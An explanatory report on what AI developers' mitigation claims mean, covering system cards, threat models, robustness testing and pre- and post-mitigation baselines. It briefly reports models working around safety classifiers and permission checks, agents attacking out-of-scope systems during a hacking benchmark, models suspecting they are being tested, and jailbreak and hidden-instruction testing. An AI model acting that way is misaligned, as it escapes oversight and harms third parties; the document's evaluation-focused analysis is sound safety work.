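# What mitigation claims in AI safety evaluations mean and what evidence supports them

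## How AI models are built, tested and released

When a company releases a new AI model, it usually publishes a statement about how dangerous the model could be and what the company has done about it. A mitigation is any measure that makes a stated harm from the model less likely or less severe. A mitigation claim is the developer's statement that such measures work. Developers usually also state that the residual risk, the risk that remains with the measures in place, is acceptable.

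Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude models, made a fairly typical mitigation claim in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. A system card is the report a developer publishes with a model to describe its abilities, tests and safeguards. Anthropic wrote that its mitigations make catastrophic risk from chemical and biological weapons "low, but still not negligible".

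Anthropic's claim is hard to check because it leaves four questions open. The first is which measures it covers. Anthropic names several, including filters that screen conversations as they happen, limits on who can get an exemption from those filters, payments to outsiders who report weaknesses, and security against theft of the model. The second is what the comparison is, which could be the same model with its protections off, last year's model, or a person with a search engine. The third is how the company tested the protections, and the fourth is how much risk "low" leaves, since the claim gives no number. Any claim of the form "with our safeguards, the risk of this release is low" leaves the same questions open, and answering them takes some knowledge of how developers make a model and turn it into a product.

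### From training data to a product

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which over 100 independent experts helped to write, divides AI development into six stages, from data collection to monitoring after release. A developer can add a mitigation at any stage. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 went through all six.

Developers start by collecting data. Anthropic, for example, gathered text from the public internet with its own crawler, added public and private datasets and material generated by other models, and then cleaned the data. Developers can first intervene at this stage, by removing documents that contain dangerous knowledge before the model learns from them. The next stage is pretraining, in which tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips run for weeks or months to adjust the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds to an input. This produces a base model,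 which has absorbed a great deal of information but has not yet been trained in how to behave.

In post-training, developers shape the base model's behaviour by training it further on chosen examples and by using reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs they want and penalises outputs they don't. They also teach the model to refuse certain requests. Anthropic's stated aim at this stage was an assistant that behaves in line with the company's constitution, a published document of values. Anthropic also keeps a "helpful-only" version, which follows instructions and hasn't been trained to refuse harmful ones, so that evaluators can see what the model can do when it doesn't refuse.

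The stages described so far all change the model's weights, while the next stage builds a system around the model without changing them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives GPT-5 as an example of a model and ChatGPT as an example of a system, which combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other parts. One such part is the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the developer places before every conversation. Anthropic found that safety instructions in the system prompt of its chat product improved how Mythos 5.1 handled harmful requests. Another part is the filter, a separate classifier that checks the model's inputs or outputs and can block them.

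Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights but differ in this outer layer. Fable is open to everyone, and its filters block certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos relaxes some of those blocks for people and organisations that Anthropic has vetted. Anthropic kept this arrangement for the next version, as it explained in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). When the newer Fable blocks a request, an older Claude model answers instead, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). So nobody can say how risky the model is without specifying which configuration they mean.

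Even a developer can describe a model's safeguards inconsistently. One passage of Anthropic's system card describes Mythos 5.1 as having no safeguards, and another describes it as having more permissive ones. Removing a model's filters also leaves its training in place, so it may still refuse requests. Refusals lowered scores on some of the biology tests so much that evaluators took several results from an earlier helpful-only snapshot.

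Companies release models in steps, and the first release is often to their own staff. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, put safeguards on its GPT-6 Astra model before its staff could use it widely. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists encryption of the saved model, a period of restricted use, and monitoring that alerts a person who can stop the work. Outside users whose accounts show signs of misuse may face extra monitoring, lose access to some abilities, or be banned.

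Monitoring then continues for as long as the model is in use, and it can reveal behavior that testing missed. When Anthropic monitored its internal use of Mythos 5.1, it found rare cases of the model working around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, apparently to finish its task. These and a few similar cases made up less than 0.01% of the monitored outputs.

Developers usually combine measures from several stages so that the others still work if one fails. The second key update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls this strategy defence-in-depth. It depends on the developer keeping control of the model. If a company publishes the weights, it cannot recall them, and users can remove safeguards more easily and run the model where nobody is monitoring it. A claim based on filters and account bans therefore barely applies to such a model.

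### Risk, and the things a test can measure

Risk has two parts: how likely a harm is, and how bad it would be. In a hypothetical example, a one-in-a-thousand yearly chance of an event that kills 10,000 people and a one-in-ten yearly chance of an event that kills 100 both come to ten expected deaths a year, but they call for quite different measures. If a developer says only that a risk is "low", readers can't tell whether it means the harm is improbable or small.

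The phrase also means little until evaluators state the harm. They do this with a threat model, which describes who or what could cause a harm, by what route and with what resources. The Anthropic claim above concerns a person with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, who uses the model to make and deploy a known type of chemical or biological weapon. Anthropic treats Mythos 5.1 as able to give that person significant help. It reached a different conclusion about a well-resourced team that wants to design a new weapon, because it judged that Mythos 5.1 cannot replace the scarce experts such a team would need. A threat model doesn't have to involve a malicious person. For Astra's cyber abilities, OpenAI considered attackers who misuse the model and, separately, harmful actions that the model takes without authorisation.

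The threat model also determines what counts as a failure of the protections. OpenAI worries less about a single biological answer getting past one layer of defence because it hypothesises that an attacker would need repeated, tailored help over many steps. That hypothesis seems reasonable, but any flaw in it would also weaken the claim about the safeguards.

The AI Security Institute, the British government's testing body, argued in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* that evaluators cannot translate test results into assessments of risk without detailed work of this sort. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) makes the related point that the most common kind of test shows what a model can do but not how much risk it poses. Evaluators measure at least three different things, and OpenAI's cybersecurity results for Astra include figures for each.

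Capability is what a model can do. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI reported that its model Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Because Astra might have seen some of the answers in training, OpenAI built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws, and Astra again did far better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Experts also had Astra attack a well-protected browser without giving it any ideas. OpenAI reported that Astra took 29 hours to produce a first working attack, but the build it attacked turned out to lack some of the usual protections. Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release.

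Scores like these depend on elicitation, the effort evaluators make to bring out a model's full ability. Evaluators may write better prompts, supply software tools, train the model further on similar tasks or get around its refusals. OpenAI calls its capability results a lower bound because real users may have more computing power, more attempts and better tools than the evaluators did. Refusals alone can change a result substantially. On 60 questions about hands-on laboratory know-how, Astra scored 63%, below the expert baseline of 80%, but its score rose to 90% when OpenAI counted every refusal as a correct answer. The higher figure is deliberately pessimistic, and the model's true ability presumably lies between the two, but a reader who saw only the 63% would have concluded that the model fell short of the experts.

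Propensity is what a model tends to do, out of the things it could do. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) gives the example of an AI system that communicates well but may do badly at persuasion because it has little tendency to manipulate. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) defines unsafe propensities as ones that emerge without explicit teaching and conflict with a model's intended use or safety standards.

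OpenAI tested for one such tendency after an incident in which AI agents compromised a third party's systems while running a hacking benchmark called ExploitGym. The benchmark asks a model to break into a target and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Evaluators took its hardest problems and planted a second hidden text in the surrounding test infrastructure, which the model had no legitimate reason to attack. Both models were tested with their cyber safeguards off. GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on this bait in 55.4% of cases, and Astra did so in none. OpenAI cautions against reading too much into Astra's result, because the test covers only two planted services in unusually difficult challenges.

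Robustness is how well the protections hold when someone is trying to break them. *Eval Factsheets* (2025), a proposed format for documenting evaluations, describes adversarial robustness as performance on inputs designed to cause failures. For a chatbot, these are mostly jailbreaks, prompts meant to get prohibited help from a model despite its training. In OpenAI's cyber jailbreak test, Astra refused 91.5% of the requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. Evaluators often report this result as an attack success rate, the share of attempts to get prohibited help that succeed, which would be 8.5% for Astra and 41% for Sol. The gap probably overstates Astra's advantage, because the attack prompts came from other AI models instructed to defeat GPT models, and OpenAI notes that the prompts were designed to jailbreak earlier ones. The test also left out the filters that surround Astra in normal use,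 so it measured one layer of the defences.

By coincidence, the Astra system card contains another attack success rate of 8.5%. It comes from the testing company Gray Swan, which hid malicious instructions in material that an AI agent would read during a task. This figure is the estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds with the safeguards on (for GPT-5.6 Sol it was 27.0%). The two figures measure very different things, and anyone comparing attack success rates from different tests needs to check what each one measures. Results also don't carry over between companies or subjects. FAR.AI, a research organisation, tried widely available jailbreaks on leading models for its *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) and found that robustness varied substantially across providers and domains.

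The danger from misuse depends mainly on both the model's capability and its robustness, while the danger from a model's own misbehaviour depends mainly on its capability, its propensity to misbehave and any monitoring in place. A good result for capability, robustness or propensity is not evidence about the other two.

### Thresholds and safeguards

Most leading developers now fit these measurements into a frontier safety framework, a document setting out how the company plans to manage risk as its models improve. Twelve companies published or updated one in 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Evaluators usually first ask whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, a level of ability at which some severe harm becomes a serious possibility. If it has, the company must show that its mitigations are good enough before it goes ahead.

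OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before a model that reaches the "High" level is deployed. A model that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development. Internal safety leaders review one report on capabilities and another on safeguards, assess the residual risk and make a recommendation, and the company's leadership decides. Astra was the first model that OpenAI placed at Critical, for cybersecurity. The company delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened the safeguards, then declared them sufficient in *Path to Astra*.

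GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that Anthropic originally committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate mitigations in place before a model reached the next level. Anthropic replaced that policy with a substantially different version in February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* now presents capability thresholds, and the heightened mitigations they would call for, as recommendations to the whole industry.

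It is easier to settle whether a model has crossed a capability threshold than whether its mitigations work. A company that can't tell whether its model has crossed a threshold can assume that it has. If that assumption is wrong, the company has wasted some effort and blocked some harmless requests. Anthropic did this with Mythos 5.1 for known chemical and biological weapons, and OpenAI took the same precautionary approach with Astra. A company can't safely assume that its mitigations work, because the danger remains if they don't. Once a company concedes that its model has the dangerous capability, its safety argument therefore depends almost entirely on the mitigation claim.

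Anthropic also says that it may spend less time determining whether a model has crossed a threshold when the relevant mitigations are already in place. This saves work, but if the mitigations later prove weaker than the company believed, there will be less evidence about what the model could do without them.

The fullest way to argue that a system is safe enough for a stated use is a safety case, which is a structured argument supported by evidence. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which covers all the company's models, comes close to one in its treatment of misaligned behaviour. It breaks the argument into eight numbered claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that expected harm from known misalignment is low. Critics can then challenge a particular claim instead of the overall conclusion.

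Risk ratings can change from one report to the next. In an earlier report of this kind, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) put the risk that Anthropic's models would take misaligned actions contributing to a later catastrophe at "very low, but not fully negligible". The company published the report with an outside review by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. By September 2026 Anthropic had raised its rating of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after disclosures of incidents involving model behaviour in cybersecurity tests. The rating for Mythos 5.2 in November was also low, Help Net Security reported. However, outputs from that model and its Fable twin expressed suspicion of being tested more often than those of any other recent Claude model, which Anthropic says makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict.

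## What counts as a mitigation

Anthropic's claim about Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 covers filters, limits on exemptions from those filters, payments for reported weaknesses, and security against theft. Risk managers, AI developers and government testers would not all call these four measures mitigations, because they use the word and its near-synonyms differently.

### From risk treatment to misuse safeguards

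"Risk treatment" is the broadest of the terms. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) defined it in 2009 as a process to modify risk, and Fraunhofer's *Risk Treatment*, an online glossary entry, reproduces the definition with its notes. An organisation can treat a risk by deciding not to start the risky activity, removing the source of the risk, making the harm less likely or less serious, or sharing the risk with someone else through a contract. It can also knowingly keep the risk, or increase it to pursue an opportunity. So a company that studies a danger, accepts it and releases its model unchanged has treated the risk without making anyone safer. ISO adds that treatments that deal with negative consequences are sometimes called "risk mitigation", and that a treatment can create new risks.

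The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) uses the word more narrowly. Its *AI RMF Core* (2023), the central part of a voluntary framework for managing AI risks, lists mitigating as one possible response to a risk, along with transferring, avoiding or accepting it. It also puts measuring risks and managing them under separate headings, which matters for the audits discussed below.

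*Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (Saeri, George et al., 2025) defines a mitigation as an action that reduces the likelihood or impact of a risk, which is close to everyday use. It collects 831 mitigations from 13 prominent documents. The largest group, testing and auditing, has 127 entries, and only 12% of the total are technical or security measures. Many entries don't specify which risk they are supposed to reduce. Sixteen, including "safety culture" and "avoiding hype", didn't fit any category.

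*When AI Fails, What Works?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) uses the word even more broadly. It extends the same classification using 9,705 news articles about AI incidents, from which a language model extracted how the people involved responded. One of its four new categories, "Avoidance & Denial", covers organisations that reject responsibility or dispute that any harm occurred. The paper describes these responses as a way to limit liability, not to reduce the underlying harm. Denial is therefore a common response to AI incidents but not a mitigation in Saeri and colleagues' sense.

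AI developers and government testers use narrower definitions. The *FMF Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025), published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include leading AI developers, covers "protective measures implemented on frontier models" that aim to reduce potential high-severity harms. It concentrates on weapons of mass destruction, advanced cyberattacks and dangerous autonomous behaviour by AI systems.

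The AI Security Institute's *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems* covers only "misuse safeguards", which it defines as technical interventions by developers to prevent users from eliciting harmful information or actions. This excludes safeguards against anything a model might do wrong on its own initiative. *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, the institute's summary of the same work, sorts safeguards into those that stop users getting harmful behaviour from the system, those that stop dangerous people getting access to it, and those that keep the first two kinds working over time. The summary leaves out security against theft of the model.

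Of Anthropic's four measures, filters count as mitigations under both of these last two definitions, and limits on exemptions more or less do too. Payments for reported weaknesses are a way of testing mitigations in the Forum's scheme, but they could count as maintenance in the Institute's. Neither definition covers protection against theft, even though a thief who copied the weights could run the model without Anthropic's filters. Two companies' lists of mitigations may therefore differ because the companies define the term differently.

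### The Forum's five families

The Frontier Model Forum sorts mitigations by how they work. The examples below are a small selection from its report.

| Family | What the developer does | Example | A limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability limitation | Tries to keep dangerous knowledge or abilities out of the model | Removing documents about weapons development from the training data | The model may piece together dangerous abilities from harmless material |
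| Behavioural alignment | Trains the model to respond and act as intended | Training on examples of refusals | The underlying ability stays in the model |
| Detection and intervention | Looks for dangerous use or behaviour and responds to it | A probe, which is a simple classifier that reads the model's internal computations | Developers generally have to retrain a probe for each new model version |
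| Access control | Limits who can use the model and what the model can reach | Giving only verified medical researchers a version with fewer restrictions on discussing pathogens | Checking identities has a cost in privacy |
| Supporting the wider ecosystem | Gives information and tools to others who defend against AI-enabled threats | Supporting better screening of DNA orders | The developer depends on other organisations to act |

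The families apply to misaligned behaviour as well as misuse. For instance, a probe might detect deception by the model. A developer can also confine a model to a closed computing environment so that it can do little damage if its training fails.

The Forum leaves out organisational security, risk governance and safety culture because its report covers model-level and system-level measures. This is a sensible limit for a technical report, but whether those measures work depends on what it leaves out. For example, a filter doesn't protect anyone if a manager can quietly switch it off to meet a launch date. Saeri and colleagues suggest that factors such as safety culture and competition between companies could help explain why some organisations implement mitigations better than others. They also concede that "safety culture" doesn't easily translate into a specific action, which makes its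 effect very hard to test.

### Five parts of a mitigation claim

A list of families tells a reader what kind of measure a developer is using. It doesn't tell the reader whether the measure lowers any risk. For that, a mitigation claim needs five parts:

1. A harm. "Misuse" is too broad, because a measure that hinders amateur weapon-makers may do nothing against professional hackers.
2. An intervention, meaning something that a person or company did and could have left undone.
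3. A comparison with the same situation without the intervention. The Forum calls this an "unmitigated baseline".
4. The conditions under which the claim holds. The AI Security Institute recommends that developers state which attackers they have considered and what they are assuming.
5. The size of the effect.

One claim in the Forum's own report could be more specific. The report describes a simple filter, in which a developer asks a language model whether a piece of text is harmful, and states that this can achieve high accuracy and "effectively reduce attack success". The claim names an intervention and implies a comparison, but it doesn't specify the harm, the conditions or the size of the reduction.

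Here is a fuller version, with invented numbers. "When people with an undergraduate science degree try to get our model to give prohibited help with making a known pathogen, a language model that checks every answer lowers their success rate from 40% without the check to 5% with it. This holds for people who can reach our model only through our website and who spend up to ten hours trying."

The new version is much easier to argue with. A critic can object that a serious attacker would spend more than ten hours, or that the 40% comes from a model already trained to refuse and so doesn't show what an unprotected model would do. A critic can also point out that the numbers are only about getting help from the model. The resulting reduction in attacks needs a separate estimate, which depends on how many people try and what else stands in their way.

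Developers often won't be able to fill in all five parts, especially the last. A claim with a missing number can still be useful if the developer says the number is missing. Using a word like "effective" or "robust" in its place only makes the gap harder to see.

The five parts also help settle whether an unclear case counts as a mitigation. Some of what developers offer as reassurance lowers a risk, some measures it, and some only describes it.

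### Weak models and unenforced rules

Suppose a company tests a model, finds that it can't give meaningful help with biological weapons, and releases it with no special protections. The release may well be safe. AI Lab Watch's *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* distinguishes between showing that a system is safe because it lacks dangerous capabilities and showing that it is safe even if it has them. The company's finding is an argument of the first kind. It describes the risk rather than a mitigation, since nobody has done anything that could be removed to compare the risk with and without it.

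The argument for calling a model's weakness a mitigation is that the weakness is sometimes deliberate. If the company had removed dangerous material from the training data, the Forum would classify that as capability limitation, and the company could compare its model with one trained on the full data. A company that filtered its data can claim a mitigation, but one whose equally weak model never developed the dangerous capability can only report a test result.

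The distinction has become more important as models have improved. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes how several developers added precautionary protections in 2025, when they lacked firm evidence that their models had dangerous abilities but could no longer rule them out. Anthropic did so with Claude Opus 4, and OpenAI with GPT-5-Thinking and ChatGPT Agent.

A usage policy that nobody enforces only describes what the company would like its users to do. The AI Security Institute says developers should turn a statement that users "are not allowed to" do something into a requirement that safeguards prevent them from being able to do it. An unenforced policy doesn't meet that requirement, and it is unlikely to deter someone planning a cyberattack, who is already willing to break more serious rules.

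Such policies do count as controls in general risk management. ISO's 2018 guidelines, which the European Union Agency for Railways' *Control* quotes, define a control as a measure that maintains or modifies risk, and expressly include policies. Including them has some justification, because some users do follow rules, particularly employees of companies that could lose a contract, and a written policy gives the developer grounds to close an account later. But ISO adds that controls "may not always exert the intended or assumed modifying effect", so a developer who wants to count the policy as a mitigation has to show that it changed what people did. It might change what careless users do, but the best guess is that it has roughly no effect on determined attackers.

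### Audits and incident reports

Audits and incident reports are harder to classify, partly because experts rate them highly. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues, 2024) surveyed specialists on 27 measures against four kinds of risk: disruption of critical sectors, damage to democratic processes, threats to public safety such as chemical and biological weapons, and harmful bias. Of the 303 people invited, 76 completed the survey.

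Sharing reports of safety incidents and security threats ranked highest, with 70% to 91% of respondents, depending on the risk, agreeing that it would be effective. The figures were 70% to 86% for risk assessments before release, 62% to 87% for outside audits before release, and 51% to 84% for filtering inputs and outputs, which directly affects what a user can get from a model. When respondents chose the ten measures that would work best together, almost two-thirds included outside audits.

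An audit on its own measures a risk without reducing it. If an auditor finds that a model can help build a weapon and the company releases the model without acting on the finding, the danger is the same as it would have been without the audit. It could even be greater if the company advertises the audit and its customers become less careful. An incident report likewise documents harm, or a near miss, that has already occurred.

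The opposite view is that audits and incident reports count as mitigations because people act on the results. An audit can lead a company to fix a flaw or cancel a release, and a report from one company can help another avoid the same accident. Several respondents compared incident reporting with the systems used in aviation. NIST gives this view some support. It separates measuring from managing, but it includes plans to communicate about incidents under risk treatment, and NIST workshop slides list monitoring and information sharing among the measures for responding to risks.

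The survey's design favours this view. Uuk and colleagues told respondents to assume that each measure was legally required, properly carried out and supervised by a capable regulator. Such a regulator would presumably act on an audit's findings, so respondents were rating the audit together with the regulator's response. Uuk and colleagues acknowledge that these assumptions may have led the survey to overestimate the practical effect of some measures. Industry was also underrepresented, making up 17.2% of those invited but 7.9% of respondents. The percentages show how many respondents expected a measure to work, not how much risk it would remove. Uuk and colleagues call for evidence on risk reduction, including data on changes in incident rates.

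An audit scheme is best classified as a measurement until someone specifies what action follows from it. The claim that an independent auditor reviewed a model describes a measurement, while the claim that the auditor can block its release describes a mitigation. The effect of that mitigation would be the number of dangerous releases the auditor stopped or changed, compared with what the company would have done alone.

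### Delays and defences outside the company

Delaying a release lowers risk for as long as the delay lasts. Suppose a model, once public, would have a steady 1% chance per year of contributing to a disaster, and the company will retire it on a fixed date. Releasing it three months late removes about a quarter of a percentage point of risk. The benefit can be much larger if the company uses the time to build better protections, or if governments and other companies use it to prepare. OpenAI, for example, held back parts of Astra's release while it strengthened the safeguards.

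NIST lists avoiding a risk separately from mitigating it, which points to a different classification. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) advises that when a system presents unacceptable risks, development and deployment should stop until the organisation can manage them. On this reading, a company pauses when it has no adequate mitigation. A delay also leaves the model unchanged. The company's staff may still be using it, and someone could still steal it.

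At least one developer has treated withholding a model and mitigating its risks as alternatives. *Silent Revision* (2026), a study of changes to AI developers' safety frameworks, describes a framework that originally ruled out releasing any model at the "high" risk level. The developer later changed the rule to allow deployment if mitigations reduced the risk to "moderate" or lower, and noted the change in its changelog. Under the new rule, the decision to deploy such a model depends entirely on the developer's judgement of its mitigations. The accuracy of that judgement didn't matter before, because a model at that level stayed inside the company.

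Delay is still a mitigation in the ordinary sense, because somebody acts and the harm becomes less likely. But the claim should state how long the delay lasts and what will have changed by the end. In the Forum's staged deployment, a developer starts with a small group of users and widens access as it gains confidence, so the delay is partial and its length depends on that confidence.

DNA synthesis screening can lower a risk without any change to the model or its release. Companies that make DNA to order can check each order and refuse to supply sequences from dangerous pathogens. If a chatbot gives someone good instructions but no supplier will fill the order, harm is less likely. The January 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* makes the general point that stronger defences in society could keep the added risk from AI low even as models become more capable.

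The AI Security Institute's definition of a mitigation covers only what developers do themselves, which keeps responsibility clear. A developer that merely mentions that DNA suppliers screen their orders is describing the conditions in which it releases its model, and can't claim credit for the screening. If it pays for better screening software, the Forum would count that as support for the wider ecosystem. The developer should then compare the result with the screening that would have existed without its money, which may already have been quite good. It also needs to state which suppliers use the software, since an attacker will look for one that doesn't.

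### Rival models

Developers sometimes defend a release by arguing that people can already get equally dangerous help from another developer's model. The January 2025 *International AI Safety Report* uses the term "marginal risk" for the risk that an open release adds compared with existing alternatives. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) accepts the basic reasoning that releasing a model's weights adds little risk if the model only reproduces abilities that are already cheap and easy to find. However, most evaluations still don't systematically compare models with those alternatives, so developers often make the argument without the evidence it needs.

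Even with good evidence, the argument only describes a risk and doesn't lower it, because making a comparison isn't an intervention. The case for including it in a mitigation claim is that restrictions should be proportionate to the risk they remove. A burdensome restriction on one model achieves little if attackers can switch to another in five minutes, and it hinders legitimate users. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allows the company to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

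A developer that says its release adds almost no danger because rivals' models are just as dangerous can't also claim that its safeguards make the world much safer. If attackers can easily get the same help elsewhere, those safeguards don't reduce the total danger by much. The developer can still make the smaller claim that they reduce its own contribution to the harm.

The argument also becomes weaker each time someone uses it. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that using existing models as the baseline could let the overall risk grow exponentially. Suppose each new model is 10% more dangerous than the last, and each developer compares its model with the latest release. Each step looks minor, but after ten steps the risk is about 2.6 times the original level. The January 2025 *International AI Safety Report* therefore recommends that companies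 or regulators set a level of tolerable risk and then compare marginal risk against it. The problem is worst for models with published weights, because a company can't withdraw the weights if it discovers that it misjudged the baseline.

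## What the model would do without the mitigation

A mitigation's effect is the difference between how a model behaves with it and without it. A developer can test the protected model directly but needs a stand-in for the unprotected one, such as a rival model, and different stand-ins give very different estimates of the effect.

### Five baselines

Suppose evaluators give volunteers tasks that require dangerous knowledge, and volunteers using a newly released model complete 10% of the tasks. The table gives invented results for five other groups, who do the same tasks with a different model or with no model.

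| Baseline | Tasks completed | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, before any training in how to behave | 25% | What did post-training and the filters change overall? |
| Helpful-only model | 60% | What could people get if the model never refused and nothing blocked its answers? |
| Previous released model | 15% | Is the new product safer than the one it replaces? |
| Model deliberately fine-tuned for the worst case | 70% | What could a skilled attacker get by retraining the model? |
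| No model, only books and a search engine | 8% | How much does the release add to what people can already do? |

The company could truthfully report that its protections cut dangerous help by 50 percentage points, that its new model is 5 points safer than its old one, or that the release makes people 2 points more successful at such tasks. Only the 50-point figure, which compares the release with the helpful-only model, measures the effect of the protections. It is more informative alongside the result for people with no model. Without protections, the model would have raised people's success rate by 52 points, so the protections removed 50 of those 52 points.

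The base model is usually a poor baseline. It hasn't learned to follow instructions, so it may do badly on a test even if it absorbed the relevant knowledge in pretraining. Post-training adds useful skills along with refusals. In the example, the fall from 25% to 10% understates the effect of the protections because post-training also made the model much more capable.

Testing a helpful-only model gives a closer measure of the effect of refusals and filters. Anthropic tested one for the system card of Claude Opus 4.8, a model from May 2026. Evaluators gave the helpful-only version simulated social media tools and told it to run a campaign to depress voter turnout or, in a separate scenario, to inflame divisions between groups. On average it met 73.3% of the 70 success criteria for the first campaign and 55.1% for the second. The fully trained version refused almost immediately. The helpful-only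 version of the previous model, Opus 4.7, met 57.1% and 46.8%, so the underlying ability had grown, which the refusals alone would not have shown.

Customers deciding whether to upgrade need to know how a new model compares with the previous release when both have their safeguards on, but that comparison can hide a change in the underlying danger. On most of Anthropic's cybersecurity tests, Opus 4.8 was somewhat more capable than Opus 4.7 with the safeguards off and performed about the same with them on. Comparing only the protected versions would miss that the safeguards were holding back more capability in Opus 4.8.

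The worst-case model matters when attackers can retrain a model. They can do this if the developer publishes the weights or someone steals them. Some companies also let customers fine-tune a model through a paid service, which can weaken its refusals.

The world without the model is the hardest baseline to define, because other AI models exist and keep improving. Anthropic gives an example of this baseline in its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons: a world with only the best AI models of 2023. A fixed date avoids the weakness of comparing a model with its latest rival, which is that the baseline rises with each release. But a 2023 baseline will probably become harder to use, since evaluators will need to find people who can still work the way they did in 2023.

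### The missing "before" version

OpenAI helped establish the terms "pre-mitigation" and "post-mitigation" with the first version of its Preparedness Framework, published as a beta in December 2023. The company planned to rate each model's risk before and after mitigations. It would release a model only if the post-mitigation rating was "medium" or lower, and continue developing one only if that rating was "high" or lower. The pre-mitigation rating was meant to reflect the worst known case, so OpenAI planned to test base models as well as versions fine-tuned for particular kinds of misuse. "Pre-mitigation" therefore covered at least two of the five baselines from the beginning.

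The terms "pre-mitigation" and "post-mitigation" suggest that a company builds a model, tests it, adds protections and tests it again. This can be roughly what happens with filters, but it often isn't with refusal training, as Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) explain in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*. A developer may train a model to be helpful and to refuse dangerous requests during the same stage. In that case, a fully helpful version that didn't refuse never existed, so the developer has to build a helpful-only version specially for the evaluation.

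A specially built version can make the unprotected model look less dangerous than it is, because the additional training might damage the model's abilities or leave some refusals in place. Bowen and colleagues checked for both problems by retraining five of Meta's Llama 3 models to comply with harmful requests. The models' scores on multiple-choice chemistry questions changed by no more than two percentage points. Their refusal rates on a set of dangerous open-ended questions fell from 46–84% to 3–21%.

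Those results suggest that a helpful-only version can preserve most of a model's knowledge, although the worst of the five still refused 21% of the time. The accuracy of the open-ended answers was less reassuring. It should have risen because the retrained models refused much less, but it rose in only one of the five and fell in three. The automated grader may partly explain this, because some of its scores were inconsistent with each other. Bowen and colleagues trust the multiple-choice scores more as a measure of dangerous capability.

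Companies also mean different things by an unprotected model. Bowen and colleagues point to a Meta study of models "without guardrails" that still refused requests. In the Opus 4.8 system card, Anthropic describes the helpful-only version in one passage as having no safeguards and in another as having "reduced harmlessness training", which could leave some of the training in place. Retraining a model not to refuse also doesn't restore documents that the developer removed before pretraining, so the resulting model still reflects the data filtering.

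### Testing a model both ways

In March 2025, Bowen and colleagues at FAR.AI defined a pre-mitigation model as one with no safety mitigations, which doesn't refuse any request and is at least as capable as the post-mitigation model on uncontroversial subjects. A post-mitigation model has mitigations such as refusal training or filtering, and is usually the version that the public can use.

They argue that companies should report evaluations of the model both with and without mitigations. The pre-mitigation result estimates what someone could do after getting around every protection, and the post-mitigation result shows how the protected model responds. There are four possible combinations of the two results.

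| | The protected model consistently refuses dangerous requests | The protected model often complies |
|---|---|---|
| **No dangerous capability found** | Probably safe to release, even with published weights | Possibly safe to release, but the developer needs better safeguards before it builds a more capable model |
| **Dangerous capability found** | Possibly safe if the company controls access and protects the weights, but unsafe to publish | Unsafe to release in any form without stronger safeguards |

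The top row depends on good elicitation. The left column has a similar weakness, since a model that refuses every request in a test may still comply with a request that nobody tried.

Bowen and colleagues illustrated the grid with four models: OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. Developers have since released far more capable models, so the results are now useful mainly as an example of the method. The researchers couldn't get pre-mitigation versions, which companies usually keep private, so they used the deployed models instead. To estimate dangerous capability, they gave the models roughly 400 multiple-choice questions from the chemistry dataset WMDP-Chem. The questions test knowledge related to weapons but look harmless enough that the deployed models almost never refused to answer them.

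For the refusal test, GPT-4o rewrote the multiple-choice questions as open-ended requests that a person planning an attack might make. A separate classifier flagged 39 of these as unsafe, and an automated grader checked whether each model complied with those 39.

| Model | Accuracy on multiple-choice questions | Compliance with dangerous requests |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| o1 | 70–75% | 10–15% |
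| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | 10–15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 10–15% |

GPT-4o and o1 had similar knowledge but responded to dangerous requests very differently, which a test of only capability or only refusals would have missed. A model's place in the grid also depends on the limits evaluators choose. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (2025), a summary of the work by Bowen and colleagues, uses limits of 60% for accuracy and 20% for compliance, which it calls arbitrary. By those limits, GPT-4o needed stronger safeguards before any release, o1 might be safe if OpenAI controlled access to it, and the other two might be safe even with published weights. If the accuracy limit were 80%, none of the four would count as having a dangerous capability.

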